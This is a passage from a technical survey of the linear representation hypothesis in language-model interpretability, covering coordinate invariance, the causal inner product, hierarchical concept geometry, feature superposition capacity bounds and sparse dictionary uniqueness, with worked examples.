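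A probe's weights and a steering vector are both lists of numbers, and researchers often compare them by their cosine. If both are $(1,1)$ in the old coordinates, the cosine is 1. In the new coordinates the probe is $(1,0.1)$ and the steering vector is $(1,10)$, so the cosine falls to about 0.20 even though the feature hasn't changed. The comparison is meaningful only if we have a reason to prefer one set of coordinates.

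### Stating which changes don't matter

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, propose that anyone who makes a claim about a representation should specify:

- the equivalence group $G$, which is the set of coordinate changes that count as mere redescription
- the kind of object the claim is about, such as a displacement or a readout, and how it changes under $G$
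- the procedure $F$ that produces the object from the activations
- the predicate $P$, which is the property that the claim ascribes to the object.

These have to fit together. If $\phi$ is the representation and $g$ is any coordinate change in $G$, then

$$F(g\cdot\phi)=g\cdot F(\phi)\quad\text{and}\quad P(g\cdot m)=P(m).$$

The first equation means that we get the same object whether we change coordinates before or after running the procedure. The second means that the change of coordinates can't turn a true claim about an object $m$ into a false one. Yao and colleagues compare three groups:

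| Allowed coordinate changes | What they preserve |
|---|---|
| Affine: any invertible $A$, plus a shift | Dimension of a subspace, whether one subspace contains another |
| Similarities: rotation, reflection, uniform scaling and a shift | Also angles, cosines and the ordering of principal components |
| Isometries: rotation, reflection and a shift | Also lengths, distances and the reconstruction error of an SAE |

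The difference between the average activations of two classes defines the same direction under any affine change of coordinates. The leading principal component is the direction in which activations vary most, and stretching one coordinate can make a different direction the most variable. Using it therefore requires an assumption about how the coordinates are scaled, which the difference in averages does not need.

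Any claim can pass this test if $G$ is small enough, as Yao and colleagues concede. If only the identity counts as redescription, even "the third coordinate is positive" is a valid claim about the representation. They therefore measure a claim's strength by the largest group for which it passes. A group can also be too large for a useful comparison between networks. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues considered similarity measures that no invertible linear transformation changes. These measures can't distinguish two networks if each network's activation vectors for the test inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as inputs. An invertible matrix can then map one network's activations exactly onto the other's.

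### When the architecture decides

Researchers can't always choose a small group. As with the word embeddings described earlier, some changes to a network's weights alter its internal coordinates but not its outputs. A claim about the function the network computes must hold in both sets of coordinates, so $G$ has to include the change between them. Yao and colleagues call this requirement the architectural floor.

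Attention modules provide an example. Each attention head computes a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$ for every position, and the dot product $q^\top k$ determines how strongly one position draws on another. If we multiply all keys by $A$ and all queries by $A^{-\top}$, the dot products stay the same:

$$(A^{-\top}q)^\top(Ak)=q^\top A^{-1}Ak=q^\top k.$$

The query $(2,3)$ gives scores of 5 and $-1$ with the keys $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The same $A$ as before changes the query to $(2,0.3)$ and the keys to $(1,10)$ and $(1,-10)$. The scores stay the same, but the keys, which were perpendicular, are now nearly opposite. The function that the network computes therefore doesn't determine the angle between two keys.

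This matters in practice for KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can make it discard different keys. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works, but they argue that cosines can't explain why. They suggest measuring the distance between keys by the average of $(q^\top k_1-q^\top k_2)^2$ over the queries that actually occur, because this average is the same for every equivalent set of weights. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, which restricts the possible choices of $A$. The remaining choices can still stretch different planes by different amounts, so cosines remain arbitrary.

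Changing the coordinates of queries and keys doesn't affect the residual stream. In the simplified transformer described earlier, the weights could compensate for any invertible change to the stream itself. But real transformers rescale the stream according to its length before each component reads it. Their weights can generally compensate for a rotation, which preserves lengths, but not for an uneven stretch like $\text{diag}(1,10)$. Angles in the residual stream are therefore less arbitrary than angles between keys.

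Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights and that its angles are facts about it, but they argue that researchers should show that those angles are stable across training runs before generalising from them.

### One refusal direction, used in two ways

Yao and colleagues apply their scheme to a 2024 result by Arditi and colleagues, who reported that a single direction controls whether a language model refuses a request. Arditi and colleagues estimated a vector $r$ as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. They induced refusal by adding $r$ to the activation $h$, giving $h+r$, and removed refusal by projecting $r$ out of the activation.

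The effect of adding $r$ depends on its length, because adding $2r$ would move the activation twice as far. Projecting out $r$ has the same effect as projecting out $2r$, because they lie on the same line, so the projection's success is no evidence that $r$ has the right length. Yao and colleagues conclude that "a single refusal direction" is a stronger claim than either intervention supports.

The projection depends on which vectors count as perpendicular to $r$, although they describe it as depending only on the line through $r$. For example, removing the component of $(2,0)$ along $(1,1)$ leaves $(1,-1)$, which $\text{diag}(1,10)$ stretches to $(1,-10)$. If we stretch first, $(2,0)$ stays the same and $(1,1)$ becomes $(1,10)$, so removing the component along $(1,10)$ leaves about $(1.98,-0.20)$.

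This criticism is modest, because both interventions are well defined if we hold lengths and angles fixed, which is a reasonable choice in the residual stream. It matters more when people compare steering strengths across papers. One common method, Contrastive Activation Addition, gives the vectors for different behaviours the same length, while another, Activation Addition, uses the raw difference between activations, so a coefficient of 2 doesn't mean the same thing in both.

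### The causal inner product

If displacements and readouts are different objects, we need some extra structure to match them. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, derive such a structure for the last step of a language model. There the model has a final activation $h$ for the text so far and a fixed output vector $u_y$ for each token $y$ in its vocabulary. It predicts the next token with the softmax formula

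$$P(y\mid h)=\frac{\exp(h^\top u_y)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(h^\top u_{y'})}.$$

A concept, in their sense, is something that can vary while everything else about the output stays the same. Pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" express the concept male–female. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and English–French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Park and colleagues then distinguish three versions of the LRH:

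- *Subspace:* the differences $u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}}$, $u_{\text{woman}}-u_{\text{man}}$ and so on are all positive multiples of one vector $u_W$. This is the displacement claim, applied to output vectors.
- *Measurement:* a linear function of $h$ gives the log odds of the concept.
- *Intervention:* adding some vector $s_W$ to $h$ makes the concept more likely and leaves the odds of every separable concept unchanged.

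The subspace version implies the measurement version. When we divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king", the denominators cancel, so

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid h)}{P(\text{king}\mid h)}=h^\top(u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}})=\alpha\,h^\top u_W$$

for some $\alpha>0$. A trained probe may find a different direction. If French text were mostly about men, a probe for gender could make use of the language, whereas $u_W$ would not.

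The steering vector $s_W$ is generally not $u_W$. Suppose the output vectors are $(0,0)$ for "king", $(1,0)$ for "queen", $(1,1)$ for "roi" and $(2,1)$ for "reine". The gender vector is $(1,0)$ and the language vector is $(1,1)$. Adding $(1,0)$ to $h$ raises the log odds of both "queen" over "king" and "roi" over "king" by 1. Adding $(1,-1)$ instead raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 and leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged, as required, because $(1,-1)$ is perpendicular to the language vector.

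Park and colleagues connect the two vectors by redefining what perpendicular means. A causal inner product is a rule $\langle u,u'\rangle=u^\top Mu'$ under which separable concepts are perpendicular. They prove that, given enough separable concepts, $Mu_W$ is then a steering vector for $W$. In the example,

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

makes gender and language perpendicular, and multiplying the gender vector by $M$ gives $(1,-1)$.

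To estimate $M$ for a real model, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so that French words are about as likely as English words to refer to a man. This narrows down $M$ but doesn't determine it, so they use the simplest remaining choice, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors. For the four words above, this gives exactly $4M$. The assumption is necessary because if the vocabulary had a second word with the same vector as "king", a larger share of masculine words than of feminine words would be English. The resulting steering vector would be proportional to $(6,-7)$, and adding it would make "roi" less likely relative to "king".

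The causal inner product meets the architectural floor at the final layer. We can replace every output vector $u$ by $Au$ and every hidden state $h$ by $A^{-\top}h$, for any invertible matrix $A$, without changing any prediction. This can change the ordinary dot product between two output vectors, but it doesn't change their causal inner product, because the covariance matrix changes with $A$ and cancels its effect.

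Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. For each word pair expressing a concept, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the difference between its two words' vectors lined up with that direction. The pairs lined up much better than random word pairs for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. The French–Spanish direction also distinguished French from Spanish passages in Wikipedia, but the male–female direction didn't. When they added increasing multiples of the male–female steering vector to the model's representation of "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

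The steering results are weaker evidence than they look. At the final layer, adding $s$ to any activation changes the log odds of "queen" over "king" by exactly $s^\top(u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}})$. If this number is positive, adding more of $s$ is guaranteed to raise the log odds steadily. The substantive finding is that different word pairs share a direction, which was not guaranteed and did not hold for pairs of a thing and its part.

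Lee and colleagues object that people use these theorems to justify linear methods throughout a network, although the proofs rely on the softmax formula and cover only the final layer. Park and colleagues say they don't address intermediate layers, yet probing and steering often work best in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model that Lee and colleagues cite, layer 15 worked best for traits such as refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness.

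Lee and colleagues also suggest a way to connect the versions at any layer. If we add $\alpha v$ to $h$, the reading $h^\top v$ rises by $\alpha\|v\|^2$, so intervening along $v$ changes the measurement along $v$. But this holds for every vector in every network and concerns only the reading, so it doesn't show whether the later layers respond.

### Hierarchical concepts

Many concepts have no natural opposite. For example, no set of word pairs differs only in whether the word means "animal" or "not an animal". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to these concepts by adding a condition. A vector for "animal" must make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of concepts below it in the hierarchy, such as mammal versus bird.

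This condition implies that the animal vector has the same dot product with the output vector of every animal word. If the dot product were larger for "dog" than for "cat", steering towards animals would also favour dogs over cats. Park and colleagues prove that, with a suitable choice of origin, the dot product is a positive constant for animal words and zero for all others. They use the constant to give the vector a length, which lets them add and subtract concepts. They then prove that a concept's vector is perpendicular to the step down to a narrower concept:

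$$v_{\text{animal}}\perp v_{\text{mammal}}-v_{\text{animal}},\qquad v_{\text{animal}}\perp v_{\text{bird}}-v_{\text{mammal}}.$$

Perpendicular here means having a causal inner product of zero. The vectors $(1,0,0)$ for animal, $(1,1,0)$ for mammal and $(1,0,1)$ for bird satisfy both conditions. The vector for each kind of animal is the animal vector plus its own perpendicular part. The vectors for a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form the corners of a polytope.

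To test this, Park and colleagues took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Using the language model Gemma-2B, they estimated a vector for each category from the output vectors of some of its words, then projected the output vectors of other words onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words, held-out members of the noun categories scored near 1 and random words near 0. This pattern disappeared when they shuffled the output vectors among the words.

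The method works only for concepts whose words are single tokens, so it can't express that Babe Ruth was a baseball player. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives this example and extends the study of hierarchies to multi-token names and to intermediate layers.

### Would random vectors look the same?

In a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular. With 2,000 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.02. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, therefore argue that the orthogonality and polytope results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They found similar right angles when they made the same plots for sadness and joy, and for meaningless collections of words. They point out that if the model encoded sadness and joy as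 opposites, joy words should have negative values along the sadness direction, not values around zero. They also attribute the right angles partly to whitening, the change of coordinates that turns the causal inner product into the ordinary dot product, because it equalises the variance in all directions and so helps to make unrelated vectors perpendicular.

The objection also applies to the earlier paper. Park, Choe and Veitch found that most pairs of their 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular, but unrelated vectors would also be nearly perpendicular.

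Park replied on the forum LessWrong that the sadness plot didn't use an estimated vector for joy. When he estimated both vectors, their cosine was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference sadness − joy was 0.68, far from a right angle. The 0.68 is weak evidence, since two unrelated vectors of equal length would give 0.71. Park also conceded that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and he and his colleagues added new ones.

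In one baseline, they replaced each concept's parent in the hierarchy with a random concept, and the right angles disappeared. Lee and colleagues call this result trivial, and the arithmetic supports them. If $v_{\text{mammal}}$ and $v_{\text{random}}$ are nearly perpendicular, then

$$(v_{\text{mammal}}-v_{\text{random}})^\top v_{\text{random}}\approx-\|v_{\text{random}}\|^2,$$

which can't be close to zero unless the random vector is.

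The same arithmetic also weakens the original objection. For a true parent and child, a right angle requires $v_{\text{mammal}}^\top v_{\text{animal}}=\|v_{\text{animal}}\|^2$, and independent random vectors don't satisfy this. But right angles could also arise trivially, because every mammal word is also an animal word. Suppose "dog", "sandwich", "France" and "diamond" have mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1, and we estimate a concept's vector by averaging its words. (Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate.) A nonsense parent containing all four words is $(\frac14,\frac14,\frac14,\frac14)$, and a nonsense child containing "dog" and "sandwich" is $(\frac12,\frac12,0,0)$. Their difference is $(\frac14,\frac14,-\frac14,-\frac14)$, which is perpendicular to the parent. Park and colleagues found this effect in real data, where shuffled concepts still produced right angles as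 long as the child's words were a subset of the parent's.

The most informative baseline removes the overlap by estimating parent and child from different words. In the toy example, if we estimated the child from "dog" and the parent from "sandwich" and "France", the cosine would be $-0.58$ instead of 0. Park reports that under this split the right angles vanished for shuffled concepts but remained for the real ones. Neither high dimension nor shared words explains why they remained. But right angles under this split mean that mammal words contain as much of the animal vector as other animal words do, which is close to what the projections of held-out words had already shown. The right angles are therefore better seen as a consequence of a shared animal component than as separate evidence of a hierarchy.

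### Why networks might represent features linearly

One theory attributes linearity to how language models make and learn predictions. According to Lee and colleagues, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang and colleagues, 2024) shows that softmax and cross-entropy promote linear structure. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss, the negative log of the probability the model gave to the correct next token.

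An idealised case shows how this could work. Suppose a model's predictions match the data perfectly. Suppose also that whenever the context changes from $x$ to $x'$, the log odds of "queen" over "king" change by the same amount as those of "woman" over "man". Since softmax makes log odds linear in the final activation,

$$\big(h(x)-h(x')\big)^\top\big[(u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}})-(u_{\text{woman}}-u_{\text{man}})\big]=0.$$

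If the differences between activations span the whole space, the expression in square brackets must be zero, so the two displacements are equal. In real text, the two log odds don't change by exactly the same amount. After "Long live the", for example, the odds of "queen" over "king" depend on things that have little to do with "woman" and "man". We should therefore expect the displacements to be approximately parallel at best. The argument also covers only the final layer, so it can't explain why linear methods often work better in the middle layers.

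Another theory is that linearity comes from how often words occur together in the training data. Lee and colleagues cite experiments by Merullo and colleagues on two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B. A linear map could take the model from a subject to a related object when the pair often appeared together, as countries and their capitals do, but it failed for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. It is still unknown whether frequency causes the linearity.

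Co-occurrence could also account for the geometry of hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a prediction for word2vec, an early method that learns embeddings from how often words appear near each other. The leading principal components of its embeddings should separate the broadest WordNet categories, and later ones finer categories. Both word2vec embeddings and the representations of large language models showed this pattern. On this account, a hierarchy can shape the representation even if the concept directions aren't exactly perpendicular.

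## How many features fit when few are active

In the weighted-sum version of the LRH, an activation is $h=Az$, up to a constant offset. The columns $a_1,\dots,a_m$ of $A$ are the feature directions, and $z$ lists the strengths of the features. If there are more features than dimensions, different lists of strengths can produce the same activation. For example, three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero, so an input with all three features at strength 1 has the same activation as one with none. This can't happen if at most one feature is active at a time, because the activation then lies along that feature's direction and its length gives the strength. The number of dimensions $d$ a network needs therefore depends on both the number of features $m$ and the largest number that can be active at once, $k$.

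### Counting nearly orthogonal directions

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, construct nearly orthogonal directions by setting every coordinate to $1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ at random. Every vector then has length 1. For any two of them, the probability that their dot product exceeds $\mu$ in size is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. There are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds $\mu$ is less than $m^2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. As long as this is no more than 1, a set without such a pair must exist, which allows

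$$m=e^{d\mu^2/4}$$

directions. The number grows exponentially with $d$, but it also depends heavily on $\mu$. With 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives about $6\times10^{17}$ directions for $\mu=0.2$ and 28,000 for $\mu=0.1$. For $\mu=0.05$ it gives 13, which is useless because the space has 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions.

Small dot products can also add up. If ten active features each contribute 0.1 to the reading of an absent feature, that feature appears to be fully active. Compressed sensing, the branch of signal processing that studies how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, therefore uses a condition on whole combinations of directions. $A$ satisfies the restricted isometry condition of order $s$, with constant $\delta_s<1$, if

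$$(1-\delta_s)\|z\|^2\le\|Az\|^2\le(1+\delta_s)\|z\|^2$$

for every $z$ with at most $s$ non-zero entries. In words, $A$ roughly preserves the length of every sparse vector, even though it must send some other vectors to zero. Two lists with at most $k$ active features differ in at most $2k$ places, so if $\delta_{2k}<1$, they can't produce the same activation. (Uniqueness when $A$ itself is unknown needs a separate theorem, which comes later.) Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, cites a 2008 result by Candès that if $\delta_{2k}<\sqrt2-1\approx0.41$, an efficient algorithm can recover $z$, and small amounts of noise cause only small errors.

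Near-orthogonality gives only a weak guarantee of restricted isometry. If all dot products are at most $\mu$ in absolute value, then $\delta_s\le(s-1)\mu$. With $\mu=0.1$ and $s=20$, this bound is 1.9, which is too large to be useful. Random directions do much better than this worst case because their dot products have different signs and partly cancel.

### Stored features and readable features

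Garg and colleagues point out that researchers often treat the weighted-sum and readout versions of the LRH as one claim. They call the weighted-sum version *linear representation* and the readout version *linear accessibility*. For accessibility, each feature's probe vector $b_i$ must satisfy $|b_i^\top h-z_i|<\varepsilon$ for every allowed input, where $\varepsilon$ is some tolerance. If both hold, then

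$$b_i^\top h=\sum_j z_j\,b_i^\top a_j,$$

so $b_i^\top a_i$ must be close to 1, and the dot products of $b_i$ with the other features' directions must be small.

Feature directions don't have to be nearly perpendicular for probes to recover the features' strengths exactly. Suppose "cat" has the direction $(1,0)$ and "happy" has the direction $(1,1)$, 45 degrees away. If "cat" has strength 2 and "happy" has strength 3, the activation is $(5,3)$. Its dot product with the probe $(1,-1)$ is 2, the strength of "cat", and its dot product with the probe $(0,1)$ is 3, the strength of "happy".

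The three directions in the plane show that linear representation doesn't guarantee linear accessibility. If only one feature is active, a nonlinear decoder can compare the activation with the three directions and recover that feature's strength exactly. A linear probe for the first feature should output 1, 0 and 0 on the three directions, which sum to 1. But the directions sum to zero, so the probe's outputs must too, and at least one of them is wrong by 1/3 or more.

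Garg and colleagues also construct an extreme case from nearly perpendicular vectors $c_i$, $u$ and $v$, setting $a_i=c_i+\lambda u$ and $b_i=c_i+\lambda v$. With $\lambda=3$, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, while each feature's direction has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own probe. All the features are still linearly accessible if $d$ is large enough. This can't happen if all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and the error is small, because each probe must then point in nearly the same direction as its feature. SAEs also have an encoder vector and a decoder vector for each feature, and on this account neither is the "true" feature vector.

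### The capacity bounds

For a nonlinear decoder, classical results in compressed sensing show that

$$d=O\!\left(k\log\frac mk\right)$$

dimensions are enough, where $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant times". Among all the lists of strengths that reproduce $h$, the decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, the same quantity that the SAE penalty uses. With suitable directions, this recovers every list with at most $k$ active features exactly.

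Linear probes need more dimensions, but Garg and colleagues prove that $O(k^2\log m)$ is enough for a fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$. They choose directions whose dot products are all below $\varepsilon/k$ and use each direction as its own probe, so the total interference from $k$ active features is below $\varepsilon$. Setting $\mu=\varepsilon/k$ in the count of nearly orthogonal directions gives the bound.

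They also prove that any choice of directions and probes needs at least

$$d=\Omega\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac mk\right)$$

dimensions, where $\Omega(\cdot)$ means "at least a constant times". The proof looks at the $m\times m$ matrix of dot products $C_{ij}=b_i^\top a_j$. Its rank is at most $d$, because all the vectors have only $d$ coordinates, and its diagonal entries are close to 1. By a 2003 theorem of Alon, a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if $d$ is too small, every group of $m/(4k+1)$ features includes a pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/k$.

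These pairs form the edges of a graph. Turán's theorem gives a lower bound on the number of edges in such a graph, which implies that some probe $b_i$ picks up interference from at least $2k$ other features. For at least $k$ of them, the interference has the same sign. If exactly $k$ of these same-sign features are active in an input, they change the reading for feature $i$ by more than $\varepsilon$, even though feature $i$ is absent.

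For a million features with ten active at once, setting all constants to 1 and using natural logarithms gives:

| Decoder | Formula | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, sufficient | $k\log(m/k)$ | 115 |
| Linear, necessary | $k^2\log(m/k)/\log k$ | 500 |
| Linear, sufficient | $k^2\log m$ | 1,382 |

The number of dimensions needed depends far more on how many features are active than on how many exist in total. At $k=100$, the nonlinear formula gives 921 dimensions, and the number sufficient for linear probes rises to about 138,000.

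These figures show how the requirements grow, but they aren't estimates for a real network because they leave out constant factors, including the dependence on the tolerance $\varepsilon$. With the explicit constants from Garg and colleagues' construction and a 1% chance that the random draw fails, ten active features out of a million need about 25,800 dimensions for $\varepsilon=0.5$ and 645,000 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. The second figure is only about a third less than the million dimensions needed to give each feature its own.

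The lower bound contains an unspecified constant from Alon's theorem, but a cruder argument gives a bound without one. The rank of a square matrix is at least its squared trace divided by the sum of its squared entries. Linear accessibility requires all but $2k$ of the off-diagonal entries in each row of $C$ to be below $\varepsilon/k in absolute value, and it also limits the sum of the squares of the remaining $2k$. For the same $k$ and $m$, the resulting lower bound is 8,000 dimensions when $\varepsilon=0.1$ and about 100 when $\varepsilon=0.5$.

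The quadratic growth remains even when each probe has a bias and a ReLU. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for any increasing activation function when features are on or off and the probe only has to distinguish the two. They leave two-layer decoders as an open problem.

### When the readout may fail on rare inputs

The quadratic growth comes from requiring the probes to work for every combination of $k$ features, including the one whose interference adds up worst. Vompa instead fixes the set of active features in advance and then draws the directions at random. The interference terms now have random signs, so their sum typically grows like $\sqrt{k/d}$ and not in proportion to $k$. Without noise, all $m$ readings are within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

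$$d\ge\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

This is $O(k\log m)$ for fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, so linear probes come close to the classical bound. For ten active features out of a million, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=1\%$, it gives about 1,530 dimensions instead of 25,800.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, find the exact threshold in a similar model where features are either on or off and a probe only has to tell which. As $k$ and $m/k$ grow, the required dimension approaches

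$$k\left(\sqrt{2\ln k}+\sqrt{2\ln(m-k)}\right)^2.$$

Above this threshold, the probability that all the readings are correct tends to 1. The formula gives about 550 dimensions for the running example, although the result is for large $k$ and $k=10$ is small.

The probability in Vompa's guarantee is over the choice of directions as well as the inputs. If inputs activate features independently of how the directions were drawn, then on average at most a fraction $\delta$ of inputs fail. But a trained network has one set of directions, which it learned from data where some features tend to occur together. In Vompa's example, "Christmas" and "December" may have similar directions because each makes the other more likely. This similarity can help on ordinary text but cause errors on "Christmas in July". The theorem doesn't cover directions learned this way, and Vompa acknowledges that the theorem's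 connection to language models is speculative.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a feature as being in linear superposition if a linear decoder explains nearly all of its variance. A feature can pass this test even if the decoder's readings are badly wrong on rare inputs. "Linearly accessible" can therefore mean accessible on every input, on most inputs or on average, and a capacity bound for one of these meanings doesn't automatically apply to the others.

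### From storing features to computing them

A network also has to compute new features from the stored ones. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it has fewer neurons than output features. If any function of the activation counted as an output feature, every layer would meet this definition, so the theorems specify the output features in advance.

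Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study a layer that computes the AND of every pair of $m$ binary features. The obvious method uses a separate neuron, $\text{ReLU}(x_i+x_j-1)$, for each of the $m(m-1)/2$ pairs. They instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a bias of $-1$, so it outputs one less than the number of active features in its subset, or zero if none are active. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, they average all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

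A neuron with the subset $\{1,2,5,9\}$ correctly outputs 1 when features 1 and 2 are both active. It also outputs 1 when only 5 and 9 are active, which is wrong for the pair 1 and 2. But few of the other neurons in the average are connected to both 5 and 9, so the error nearly disappears. For a fixed number of active features, the required number of neurons grows only as a power of $\log m$. If the inputs are in superposition, it grows roughly as $\sqrt m$ according to the paper's theorem, although its abstract gives the weaker figure $m^{2/3}$.

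These savings appear only at very large sizes, because the proof uses on the order of $(\log m)^8/\varepsilon^2$ neurons. For a thousand features, $(\log m)^8$ is about 5 million, whereas one neuron per pair would take 499,500. For a million features, it is about 1.3 billion, compared with about 500 billion for one neuron per pair.

Hänni and colleagues require the new features to be readable to within $\varepsilon$ on every input. A hyperplane that separates the activations with a feature from those without it would not be enough, because the gap between the two groups could be arbitrarily small. They prove that two features can each be separable this way while their AND remains inseparable even after another MLP layer.

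They also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all the pairwise ANDs linearly readable. They take this as evidence that real networks could use their construction, since training would start close to it. The result also weakens a common kind of evidence from probes. If a probe can read an AND from an untrained layer, reading one from a trained layer doesn't show that the network learned to compute it.

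In a deep network, small errors also grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues add layers that reduce these errors, and show that a network of width $d$ can then imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Adler and Shavit get closer to $d^2$ in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), they do this by applying a threshold after each stage to turn approximate values back into exact ones.

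Adler and Shavit also prove that $n$ neurons can compute at most $O(n^2/\log n)$ features for a broad class of problems, even though the number of features that can be stored can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Computation is limited because a network's weights have to specify what it computes. For example, there are $m!$ ways to permute $m$ features, so specifying one permutation takes about $m\log m$ bits. A layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs has only $n^2$ weights, and each holds a limited number of bits. With constants set to 1, the limit for 4,096 neurons is about 2 million features, while $d^{1.5}$ is about 262,000.

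This limit applies when the network might have to compute any chosen selection of ANDs. It is consistent with the result on pairwise ANDs, where roughly $\sqrt m$ neurons produce about $m^2/2$ outputs, because "all pairwise ANDs" is a single fixed function that takes very little information to specify. Hänni and colleagues leave the selection to the readout, whose weights they don't count.

Li and colleagues give every AND its own neuron and ask how many dimensions the stored vector needs for all the ANDs to be correct. With $m=k^4$, reading off the individual features takes about $18k\log k$ dimensions, and computing every pairwise AND directly takes about $50k\log k$. The ANDs need more dimensions because each neuron must distinguish two weak active features from one strong active feature plus interference.

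The number of features that fit also depends on whether one counts how often errors occur or how many occur on average. In one simulation with 1,024 active features out of $1{,}024^{64}$, every AND was correct in all 4,096 random draws, yet the expected number of errors was about $2.8\times10^{19}$. An unusually large reading of a single feature can make a huge number of ANDs fail together, so a very rare draw can dominate the average.

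### What the bounds can test

The upper bounds show that a few thousand dimensions could be enough to hold all the features a language model needs. This makes the LRH possible at scale, but doesn't show that any trained network satisfies it. The lower bounds can refute a claim if it specifies $m$, $k$, $\varepsilon$ and the inputs it covers. For example, if a layer represents a million features linearly, it needs at least 8,000 dimensions for linear probes to recover every combination of ten to within 0.1, so a layer with 4,096 dimensions can't do this. The bound doesn't refute a claim that allows errors on some combinations.

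Nor does a large number of readable features show that a network represents them linearly. Li and colleagues describe a nonlinear code that needs only $2k$ dimensions for any number of features. With one active feature, number $l$, the activation is $(-2l,\,l^2)$. A probe for feature $i$ computes

$$i^2+i(-2l)+l^2=(i-l)^2,$$

which is a weighted sum of the two coordinates plus a constant. The result is 0 if $i=l$ and at least 1 otherwise, so two dimensions are enough for a million features. The catch is precision, because the probe has to distinguish 0 from 1 in a sum whose terms can be as large as $10^{12}$. Without the requirement that $h=Az$, or some limit on precision, the number of features that linear thresholds can identify is unlimited.

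Evidence from trained networks is still limited. If a network stored features too densely for linear probes, a nonlinear decoder should recover more of them. Vompa tested this on the language model Qwen3-4B by replacing its activations with reconstructions from several SAEs and measuring how much the model's prediction loss rose. Nonlinear decoding didn't help consistently. The loss rose by 0.100 with an ordinary SAE, by 0.041 with one that finds features one at a time, subtracting each before looking for the next, and by 0.132 with one that refines its estimates over 16 steps.

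It is also unclear whether training leads networks to compute in superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) found no guarantee that gradient-based training reaches the constructions that theorists build by hand. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a small network that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2026) attributes the network's success to an accident of the design that mixed other inputs into the target outputs. Without this mixing, the network did no better than simple baselines that don't compute in superposition.

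In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) changed the training loss from the square of the error to its fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily. They argue that the resulting network does compute in superposition, with weights that follow a binary code. When they replaced the learned code with hand-designed codes, the loss was only 1.1 to 1.2 times that of the trained network.

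## Whether a sparse decomposition is unique

If we know the feature directions in $A$, the conditions in the previous section guarantee that an activation $h=Az$ has only one sparse list of strengths $z$. We don't know these directions for a real network, so an SAE has to learn them together with the strengths. Two different dictionaries might reconstruct the same activations equally well, in which case we can't tell from the activations alone which directions are the network's features.

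Without sparsity, any invertible matrix $R$ turns a decomposition $Az$ into another decomposition of the same activation, because $Az=(AR^{-1})(Rz)$. Sparsity reduces this ambiguity. Suppose every activation is a positive multiple of $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ or $(0,1)$. A dictionary with these three directions needs one coefficient per activation. A dictionary with only the two axes can also reconstruct every activation, but it needs two coefficients for multiples of $(1,1)$, which doubles the maximum number of coefficients per activation. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that a smaller dictionary always at least doubles this maximum, as long as the features occur in enough combinations.

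### The postulate and the uniqueness theorem

Peng and colleagues start from a postulate, which is their version of the LRH:

$$f(x)=Az(x)\quad\text{for every input }x.$$

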